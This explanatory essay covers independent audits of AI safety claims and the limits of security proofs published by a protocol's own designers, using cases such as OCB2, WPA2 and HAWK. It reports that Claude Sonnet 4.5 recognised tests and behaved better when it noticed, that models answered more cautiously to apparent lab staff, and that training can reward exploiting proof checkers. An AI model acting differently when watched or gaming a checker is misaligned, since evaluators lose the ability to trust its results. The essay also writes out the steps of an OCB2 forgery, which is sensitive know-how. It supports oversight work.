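# Independent validation of AI safety claims, and the limits of proofs published by a system's own designers

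## What does it mean to validate an AI safety claim, and who does it?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually release a new model with a safety report, often called a "system card", which lists test results and describes the precautions the company took. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, or the way the developer runs it, keeps a stated risk below a stated level. The developer also produces much of the evidence, since its staff choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. In independent validation, an outside organisation, called a validator, checks the claim and reports what it found.

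Some safety claims rest on mathematics instead of tests. A formal proof shows that a precisely defined model of a system has a precisely defined property. Designers of protocols (rules for how people or programs exchange messages or check one another's work) often publish such proofs for their own designs. These proofs need outside checking too, because even in a proof without errors, the model can differ from the system people end up running.

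In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They focus on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. They think more openness alone would not fix the problem, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want outsiders to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that everybody else can rely on. The public then has to trust the outsiders, which only helps if they saw enough and had no reason to be lenient.

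### Taking one claim apart

Suppose a developer writes, "The risk that this model causes serious harm through misuse is low." Nobody can check that claim, because "serious" and "low" are undefined. *Conformity assessment* (2019), ISO/IEC's international standard 17029 for bodies that check claims, recommends that a claim be specific enough to measure consistently against stated requirements. Suppose the developer then defines serious harm as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and low risk as less than one chance in a thousand per year. Whether the claim holds now depends on four different things.

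Validation starts with testing what the model can do. Evaluators give it questions or scenarios in areas such as hacking or biology and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. If the model cannot give real help to somebody planning an attack, there is little need for safeguards. Success in such a test shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt, better tools or another week of trying might have drawn the ability out.

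If the model does have dangerous abilities, the claim depends on the safeguards. Developers make models decline certain tasks for the general public, and they test those refusals by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. A claim about misuse also depends on computer security, because a thief who copies the model can run it without the developer's filters.

Then there is the matter of whether the tests resemble real use, and this is where the evidence is most awkward. In September 2025 Anthropic and two outside testers found that the company's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, it called the testers out or refused to answer about 13% of the time, and it generally behaved unusually well once it had noticed. Anthropic's researchers then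 suppressed the internal signals that seemed to carry this recognition, and in some cases bad behaviour increased. (It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so test-recognition explained only part of the improvement.)

A later experiment by researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, bears more directly on misuse. They kept the tasks fixed and varied who the model believed it was talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. If that pattern holds for dangerous requests, a safeguard test run by lab staff would make the safeguards look somewhat better than they are. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer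 do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

The natural remedy is to test in more realistic conditions. But Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model on its own to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance that make the final result harder to interpret.

Finally, the company's practice has to match its description. Someone has to check whether the developer tested the same version that it released, whether the monitoring software covers every customer or only most of them, and whether employees can use a version with the safeguards off. This requires looking at records and talking to staff, because asking the model questions will not settle any of it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation.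 An excellent outside test of a model's biology knowledge can still leave most of the invented claim unexamined, and press releases that mention "independent testing" rarely make that plain.

The invented claim is also narrow, because it concerns only deliberate misuse, one of four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover. The others are unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A developer could be right about misuse and still have a serious problem in another category.

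### Who is checking, and what kind of check it is

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a first-party check is one by the organisation that makes the claim, for example by the developer's own safety team. A second party, such as a hospital group deciding whether to buy the model, has an interest in the claim as a user. A third party is independent of the developer and has no such interest. All three can carry out "validation" in the standard's sense, so a claim described as "validated" may have been checked only by the developer.

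The standard lists several threats to impartiality. Bringing in a third party removes the threat of self-review, where people judge their own work. The threat of financial self-interest can remain if the third party depends on the developer's money, and so can the threat of familiarity, where the third party trusts a person instead of looking for evidence.

People in the field use several words for checks almost interchangeably, although they describe different jobs. An evaluation uses one or more tests to measure something, usually a model's abilities or behaviour. An audit is a structured check of claims and practices against stated criteria, using information that is not public. An auditor of the invented claim would read the developer's evaluation results, and would also ask how its staff chose the tests and whether they left any results out. Certification is a third party's formal statement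 that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it normally holds for a defined period. Accreditation is a formal check that the validator or certifier is itself competent and impartial.

A safety case, by contrast, is what a validator examines. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented claim, it would explain why the developer believes the model lacks certain abilities, why the safeguards would stop most attempts to use the rest, and what assumptions the one-in-a-thousand estimate depends on. A validator can then challenge the weakest step in the argument.

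Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

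### Claims about the past and claims about the future

ISO/IEC distinguish verification from validation, terms that are used interchangeably in everyday English. Verification confirms that claims about past events or results already obtained are true. Validation confirms only that claims about an intended future use or a projected outcome are plausible. The validator judges whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind the projection are reasonable.

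An outsider with the logs can verify a statement like "In June our staff put 400 biology questions to the model, and it answered 12 correctly." The same is true of "we ran these tests before release" and most other statements about company practice. But buyers and governments care about claims of risk, which concern what people the developer has never met will manage to do with the model next year. Most AI safety claims are of this kind. Verified facts can serve as premises in the argument for such a claim, but the step from them to the conclusion still needs validation.

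Waiting to see what happens is no substitute for validation, at least for rare disasters. Suppose the developer's limit is a one in a thousand risk per year, but the true risk is one in a hundred. The chance of ten years in a row without a disaster is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the higher figure. Rejecting every yearly risk above one in a thousand with 95% confidence, on the track record alone, would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. (This assumes that the years are independent and the risk is constant, which is generous for a technology that changes every few months.) The confidence has to come from other evidence, mainly tests and arguments about how the system works.

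A plausible claim can turn out false, and that would not prove that the validator did bad work. Under the standard, a validation statement reflects the situation only when it is issued. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion about an AI company could become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption is no longer true.

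ISO/IEC name artificial intelligence as a possible new application of the standard. But the standard is generic and needs a "programme", which sets the rules for a particular sector, including what a checker must examine and how. A programme can be a law, an international standard or just an agreement with one client. In AI, most are private agreements. Krywko found in September 2026 that no standard yet defined a rigorous audit, and Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues also use "verification" for checks of safety claims in general, including many that ISO/IEC would class as validation, so the word in an AI company's announcement does not necessarily mean that anyone has established a fact.

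### The organisations that do the checking

Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that lobbies for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. They fall roughly into three groups.

| Kind of validator | Examples | Typical work | Relation to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups, mostly non-profit | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio | Tests of dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour; some reviews of developers' risk reports | Access by agreement |
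| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, CAISSI (US) | Tests with a focus on security risks | Mostly voluntary cooperation |
| Commercial firms | Faculty (part of Accenture), Vals AI, accredited audit firms | Red-teaming and safeguard tests; benchmark comparisons; certification | Often a paying client |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, is probably the best known of them. It now has staff working inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research and the UK institute were the two outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

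The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the standards agency NIST. President Trump had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The institute's evaluations focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is unusual for a body that tests the same technology, and it makes the institute hard to classify as a disinterested third party.

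In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would supply embedded evaluators, who are third-party evaluators working inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. They can observe a model during training and question employees directly, which should help them check the part of a safety claim that concerns company practice. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so Faculty too fits the definition of a third party imperfectly.

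Other organisations write rules for validators and do little or no validating themselves. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It plans some pilot audits, but its co-founder Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly". The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group whose first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations and has evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Brundage, whose staff helped to write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, so the groups that write the rules and follow them are not fully separate.

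Outside testing of frontier models began in earnest in early 2023, when OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, examine GPT-4 before its release. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute that November, and in August 2024 the American one signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 the Trump administration took "safety" out of the American institute's name and refocused it on competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. AVERI launched in January 2026. That June, Trump signed an order for government review of powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).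 On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and the Accenture partnership followed on the 18th. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access, and that more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking for such evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

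## What does a proof show when a protocol's own designers publish it?

Cryptographers have published security proofs for their own designs since the 1980s, and other cryptographers have still broken some of those designs. Proofs about AI systems are too new to have a comparable record, so cryptography is the best place to learn how much to trust a proof from a system's own designers.

A security proof shows that, if certain assumptions hold, no attacker of a defined kind can break a stated property of a model of the protocol, except with some small probability. OCB, an encryption method by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway and colleagues, has such a proof. OCB encrypts whole messages so that outsiders cannot read them and the receiver can detect tampering. It does this using a block cipher, normally AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key.

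Rogaway explains in *OCB* (2023) that the proof assumes the block cipher is sound, meaning roughly that nobody without the key can tell its output from a random shuffling of all possible blocks. The attacker can choose messages for the sender to encrypt and can send forgeries to the receiver. The sender must attach a new number (a "nonce") to every message. Under those conditions, the encrypted messages look like random bits and forgeries fail, except with a probability of about s²/2^128, where s is the number of blocks the parties have processed. After 2^40 blocks, or about 18 terabytes, that probability is around one in 280 trillion. After 2^64 blocks, or about 300 million terabytes, it reaches 1 and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

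The proof is a reduction: it shows how to turn any successful attack on OCB into a successful attack on its block cipher, AES. AES has been a standard since 2001 and has survived every serious attempt to break it, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). The reduction lets people extend their confidence in AES to OCB. If AES were broken, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer give anyone a reason to trust OCB.

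### Where a proved protocol can still fail

There are four gaps between "the designers have a proof" and "the protocol is secure":

- The derivation contains an error, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises.
- The model or a definition is wrong. Real attackers can do something that the attacker in the model cannot, or users need a property that nobody wrote down.
- An assumption is false, for example because a "hard" mathematical problem turns out to be easier than people thought.
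- The implementation differs from the model, so the theorem is about a protocol that nobody is running.

A proof about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had earlier found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. These came from mistakes in the programmers' code, not from flaws in the underlying algorithms.

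### OCB2: an error in the derivation

Rogaway published OCB2, the second of three versions of OCB, in 2004 with a security proof, and ISO/IEC made it part of an international standard in 2009. In the autumn of 2018, two researchers at the Japanese company NEC broke it. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018), showed how to forge a message that the receiver accepts every time. The attacker needs one encrypted message whose contents are almost entirely known, and a few addition operations. The attack works with any block cipher, even a perfect one.

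OCB2 relies on a component called XEX*, which adds a secret mask to each block before encrypting it and, in one of its two modes, adds the mask again afterwards. Rogaway's proof had two steps. He showed that XEX* is about as good as an ideal random component, provided that nobody uses the same mask in both modes, and he showed that OCB2 would be secure with the ideal component inside it. These results don't establish that OCB2 is secure, because an attacker can make OCB2 break this condition. OCB2 masks the last block of a message once and every earlier block twice. A block that was second to last when the sender encrypted it can become the last block of a shortened forgery, and its mask is then used in both modes.

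The smallest version of the attack fits in a few lines. Write E for the block cipher under the secret key, ⊕ for bitwise addition, and L for a secret value that both sides compute from the nonce. Let len be a fixed public block that encodes the length of a full block. (Multiples of L are products in a finite field, where 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L.) The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two blocks, len and any known full block M₂. The result is:

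C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len)

The attacker knows M₂, so XORing it with C₂ gives E(4L ⊕ len). The attacker then sends the receiver a single block, C₁ ⊕ len, under the same nonce, with E(4L ⊕ len) as the authentication tag. The receiver treats this block as a last block, so it XORs the block with E(2L ⊕ len) and obtains the "message" 2L ⊕ len. It then computes the expected tag, E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len). This equals E(4L ⊕ len), the tag the attacker sent, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

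Inoue and Minematsu believed at first that their attacks left the privacy of OCB2 intact. Other groups extended the work within a few months, and the joint paper, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), includes attacks that recover whole messages. ISO began to remove OCB2 from its standards, and Rogaway now marks it "Buggy! Don't use this" on his own page.

Rogaway had stated the rule about masks in the same 2004 paper but had not noticed that OCB2 could violate it. Nobody else noticed for 14 years, and the cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". In 2013, two outside cryptographers, Aoki and Yasuda, even published their own security bounds, which they believed covered OCB2. According to Inoue and Minematsu, people widely believed that all three versions were secure because they believed the proofs were correct.

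The attacks do not affect OCB1 or OCB3, which do not combine the two modes in this way. The general strategy of the OCB2 proof was also sound. Masking the last block twice, like the others, repairs OCB2 and restores essentially the guarantee that Rogaway had claimed, and it requires only one more addition per message.

### Needham–Schroeder: a dishonest insider

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for two parties, conventionally Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity over a network. In the public-key version, anybody can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can read it. Leaving aside how they obtain each other's keys, it has three messages:

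1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number together with a fresh one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems justified in concluding that the other is there. Needham and Schroeder offered no proof and warned that protocols like theirs are prone to subtle errors that ordinary use is unlikely to expose.

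In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself published *A Logic of Authentication*, a formal system for deriving what each party may believe after a protocol has run. Their analysis of the three messages was favourable. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack. Suppose Alice starts a session with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts Alice's first message, re-encrypts it for Bob, and sends it on as if it came from Alice. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Mallory cannot read it, but he passes it to Alice, who takes it for Mallory's reply. She decrypts Bob's number and returns it, encrypted for Mallory. Mallory can now read the number and sends it to Bob, who believes that he is talking to Alice.

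Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob include his name in the second message, so Alice would notice that the reply came from the wrong person.

This failure came from the model. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had said that their logic did not deal with untrustworthy participants. That may have looked like a reasonable simplification when the users of a network were mostly colleagues and the attacker was someone tapping the line. But because the model left out dishonest participants like Mallory, no amount of checking the derivation could have revealed his attack.

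### WPA2: outsiders can get the model wrong too

Designers' bias toward their own work is only part of the problem, so a proof by outsiders doesn't solve it. WPA2, the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade, is an example. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side correctly identifies the other.

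In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published key reinstallation attacks on the four-message handshake that sets up an encryption key between a Wi-Fi device and a router. The device installs the new key when it receives the third message. If the router gets no answer, it resends that message, and the device installs the same key again. This resets the counter that is supposed to make every packet's encryption different. An attacker near the network can force this by blocking the device's answers. The device then encrypts new data with the same pseudo-random bits as old data, so an attacker who knows what one packet says can work out the other.

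Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that everything the Stanford group proved is still true, because the attacker never learns the key or impersonates anybody in the handshake. The proof did not model key installation, and nobody had written down "install each key only once" as a property to prove.

Implementations also differed in how vulnerable they were. Some Linux and Android devices wiped the key from memory after first installing it, so they installed an all-zero key the second time. Apple's iOS and Microsoft Windows violated the standard by refusing a repeated third message, which protected them from the simplest form of the attack.

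### Does it matter who wrote the proof?

A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, which is an obvious objection to treating self-published proofs as a special case. Relying on a test result means trusting the laboratory to have reported it honestly, but a reader who distrusts a proof's author can check the proof line by line, or with proof-checking software if it is in a suitable form.

The objection is right that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who publishes it. But often nobody has checked the proof, even though anyone can, because checking is slow and earns little credit. Checking can even take longer than discovery. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview took one week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, and that two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

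Checking a proof's validity tests only the derivation. The designers also chose the model behind it, including what the attacker can do, which properties count as security, and what to leave out. A reader who accepts those choices and verifies every line will confirm that the theorem follows, but may not ask whether it is the right theorem to prove. This can go wrong even when the designers are honest. If their assumptions led them to overlook an attack when they designed the protocol, the same assumptions will tend to make them overlook it again when they write the model.

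Outsiders have an advantage only if they bring a different picture. The Stanford group and Aoki and Yasuda were outsiders, and the flaws got past them. Lowe, Vanhoef and Piessens, and Inoue and Minematsu succeeded by asking what happens when somebody does a thing that the proof does not allow for. So when the author of a proof is also the designer, the best use of an independent expert's time is probably to question the definitions and the list of exclusions first, and the algebra second. (OCB2 is the reminder not to skip the algebra.)

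### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have argued about this question for more than twenty years. In 2004 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes circulated *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. Along with more technical criticisms, they objected to the phrase "provable security" because outsiders take it to promise a certainty that no reduction can provide.

A proof published by a protocol's own designers can contain errors. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, with a proof that influenced its adoption in industry standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Fortunately, other researchers soon showed that OAEP is secure when combined with RSA in particular, but people had relied on an unproved theorem for several years.

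Another complaint was that many reductions are too loose to give a meaningful guarantee at the key sizes people use. Suppose a proof turns any forgery that takes T steps into a solution of some hard problem that takes 2^60 × T steps. If the best known method for the hard problem takes 2^128 steps, the proof rules out only forgeries that take fewer than 2^68 steps. To get a guarantee of 2^128 steps, the designers would need much larger keys, but they usually keep the small keys and still mention the proof.

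Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, wrote in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer Koblitz and Menezes's claims. He thought they had misunderstood what theoretical work in cryptography does, and that their philosophical objections to it were confused. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in 2007, and argued that theorists and practitioners both tend to overlook what a security theorem means for a real system.

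In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a variant of an older protocol called MQV, with a proof and the claim that it could safely omit a certain check on public keys. Menezes, one of MQV's designers, found a flaw in the proof and attacks that worked when the check was missing. Neither man was entirely disinterested, but as a rival designer Menezes had much more reason than most readers to study the proof closely.

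The two camps disagree about few, if any, purely mathematical claims. They agree that the theorems are conditional and that some published proofs have been wrong, but they dispute whether the habit of proving things makes protocols safer overall. OCB2 offers evidence for both sides. The break supports Koblitz and Menezes, since a false proof reassured people for 14 years. But the proof also contained an exact statement of the rule that OCB2 violated, which an informal design would have lacked. That statement made it possible to identify precisely what had gone wrong and fix it with one addition.

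### TLS 1.3: analysis before the standard was final

The TLS protocol secures connections between browsers and websites. Most of the serious academic analysis of its earlier versions came after publication, when changing anything meant updating a large part of the internet. For TLS 1.3, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, invited outside researchers to analyse the drafts and gave them time to do so.

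Several teams analysed drafts of TLS 1.3, using different models and methods. In 2016 Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe studied the tenth draft, together with a proposed feature that would let a client prove its identity late in a session. They found that an attacker could combine this feature with the mechanism for resuming old sessions and impersonate the client. The working group fixed the flaw in the next draft. In an earlier version of TLS, the same flaw might have reached millions of devices before anyone found it. The final standard appeared in August 2018, after 28 drafts.

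Even so, the existing proofs did not cover the case of a party communicating with itself, and several independent teams had missed it. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described the "Selfie" attack, which exploits this gap when two parties authenticate with a key they agreed on in advance and either can act as client or server. An attacker reflects Alice's messages back to her, and she ends up in a secure session with herself while believing that she has reached Bob. The damage was small because this option is rarely used.

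### HAWK: which part did the attack hit?

HAWK is a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes confirm who sent a message. HAWK's international design team included people from Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team entered HAWK in an open contest for new signature schemes that NIST announced in 2022. Entrants publish their full specifications and security arguments, and anyone may attack the schemes. In 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, HAWK became one of nine schemes to reach the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

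HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key describes a simple grid in disguised form, and the secret key undoes the disguise. Recovering the secret key means solving the lattice isomorphism problem for this kind of grid.

The HAWK designers' proof reduces forging signatures to a problem called omSVP, in which an attacker is given short vectors in a lattice and has to produce a new one. Trivial variations don't count, because otherwise the attacker could win by negating a vector they already had. The definition of the problem therefore has to list the trivial variations, and the first list was incomplete. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP with symplectic automorphisms*, found another one that anyone can compute from public information. The assumption that omSVP is hard was therefore false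 as stated, although the finding led to no attack on HAWK itself. The HAWK team added the new variation to the list and kept the proof.

A year later, Ludo Pulles, a member of the HAWK team, and van Gent, a colleague at CWI, studied the effect of finding another symmetry of the lattice. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) showed that anyone who knew such a symmetry could look for the secret key in a lattice of at most half the size, which would halve HAWK's security in bits. They took this as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, but added that the key-recovery problem might equally be easier than people assumed.

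It was easier. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how it works:

1. From the public key alone, the attacker computes a new lattice, half the size of the original, in which one of the shortest vectors has a direct connection to the secret key.
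2. The attacker searches for the shortest vectors. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, this takes searches in 257 dimensions, where the best earlier attack needed 452.
3. One of these vectors supplies the missing symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles then turns it into a working key.

The work such a search requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The attack lowers the estimated number of elementary operations needed to recover a key from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. (Anthropic's summary that the attack halves the key strength better fits the paper's less rigorous estimates of about 2^81 and 2^147.) Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, but HAWK-512 no longer meets NIST's lowest security category, which requires roughly the strength of AES with a 128-bit key, or 2^143 by NIST's estimate.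 The attack recovers secret keys within a few hours on one server for HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version that the designers had provided as a challenge.

The attack undermines an assumption behind the proof by showing that the underlying lattice problem is considerably easier than the designers had estimated. Anyone who recovers the secret key can also solve omSVP, so omSVP is easier too. The reduction from forgery to omSVP is as valid as before, and the attack doesn't exploit an error in the derivation or a bug in the code.

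The proof did not cover the proposed key sizes. Van Gent and Pulles state that at HAWK's real parameters the reduction leads to a trivial instance of omSVP, so the proof shows only that forging a signature is at least as hard as a problem that is already easy. Larger keys would have given a meaningful guarantee but made HAWK less compact. The designers instead chose the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. This is an extreme form of the looseness that Koblitz and Menezes complained about. Even before July, HAWK's security proof did not support the figure of 2^150.

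Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security, but it would remove most of the efficiency that, as Cryptography Engineering notes, was the main reason to want HAWK. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that another cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of its becoming public, and that the team withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours. Confirmation was quick because anyone could run the code and watch it recover keys. The team had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them.

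NIST had been right to worry about HAWK's security assumptions. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Preuß Mattsson, May 2026) quoted the agency's view that a main challenge for HAWK would be a better understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions". In its report on the second round, NIST had also asked for more analysis of this same lattice problem, while observing that earlier techniques did not seem to apply to it.

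A separate claim about HAWK has also failed, even though the specification cited an independent analysis for it. The claim was that HAWK has certain extra protections, known as BUFF properties. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this for HAWK exactly as specified. Some of the BUFF definitions let attackers register public keys of their own choosing, and HAWK's reference software hardly checks a key beyond decoding it. The scheme that people had analysed appears to differ from the one in the specification.

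The contest worked as NIST intended, because no product depended on HAWK when the attack was found, whereas OCB2 had been in an international standard for nine years. But the contest came closer to missing the flaw than this suggests. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and according to Cryptography Engineering, the attack used tools that specialists already had, only more thoroughly, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The person who directed Claude's work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

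## Do computer-checked proofs, or proofs about AI systems, close these gaps?

Software can now largely close only one of these gaps, errors in the derivation. A proof assistant is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and rejects it if any step fails to follow. Most of the recent work with AI uses one called Lean. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language. Lean expands the proof into an explicit object in its underlying logic and passes that object to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the result does not depend on the rest of Lean working correctly, because the kernel must accept every proof.

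A proof checker's kernel would have caught the mistake in OCB2 by rejecting any attempted proof that OCB2 satisfies Rogaway's rule about masks.

### A false step that lasted forty years

The largest computer-checked proof so far is of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists all the basic building blocks of the finite ones. The human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced that its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced a complete version in Lean, 43.1 million lines long.

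Translating the proof exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries, or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 deviations from the published record that were more serious. The worst affected a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that a key step in a 1986 argument by Walter is false and that one particular group is a counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap.

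The classification still held. This is usual in pure mathematics, where people tend to have several reasons to believe a big theorem and can generally repair a broken step. OCB2 shows that when a security proof has an error, the result it claimed to prove can be false. The false step in group theory had been in print for 40 years, even though specialists cared a great deal about the proof, so it's hard to be confident that a few reviewers will find the errors in a long security proof.

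### Can the checker be wrong?

The kernel is software too, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in it within a week. Patrick Hulin found one, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), with help from an OpenAI model. The other, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, including false ones. Ramana Kumar had used it to publish a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about whole numbers. The usual defence is to run the same proof through an independently written kernel. But according to the developers' account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bogus proof also passed a week-old version of the main outside checker because of an unrelated bug in that checker.

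In September the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display the marks of a successful check next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the flaw that allowed this was outside Lean's kernel. Asking Lean to list the axioms behind the proof was enough to expose it.

All of these tricks took deliberate effort, and an honest mathematician is very unlikely to use one by accident. AI-written proofs are a harder case, because training that rewards a system for passing the checker can also reward it for exploiting the checker's flaws. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends that someone trustworthy write the theorem statement separately, and that several independent kernels then check the proof against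 it. These precautions matter more as proofs become too long for people to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional proof. For anyone who follows the guidance, though, the remaining risk from kernel bugs seems small compared with the other gaps.

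The theorem's statement is a bigger worry, because Lean can check that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. Lean would have accepted a proof about Needham–Schroeder that left out dishonest insiders, or a proof about WPA2 that left out the possibility of installing a key twice.

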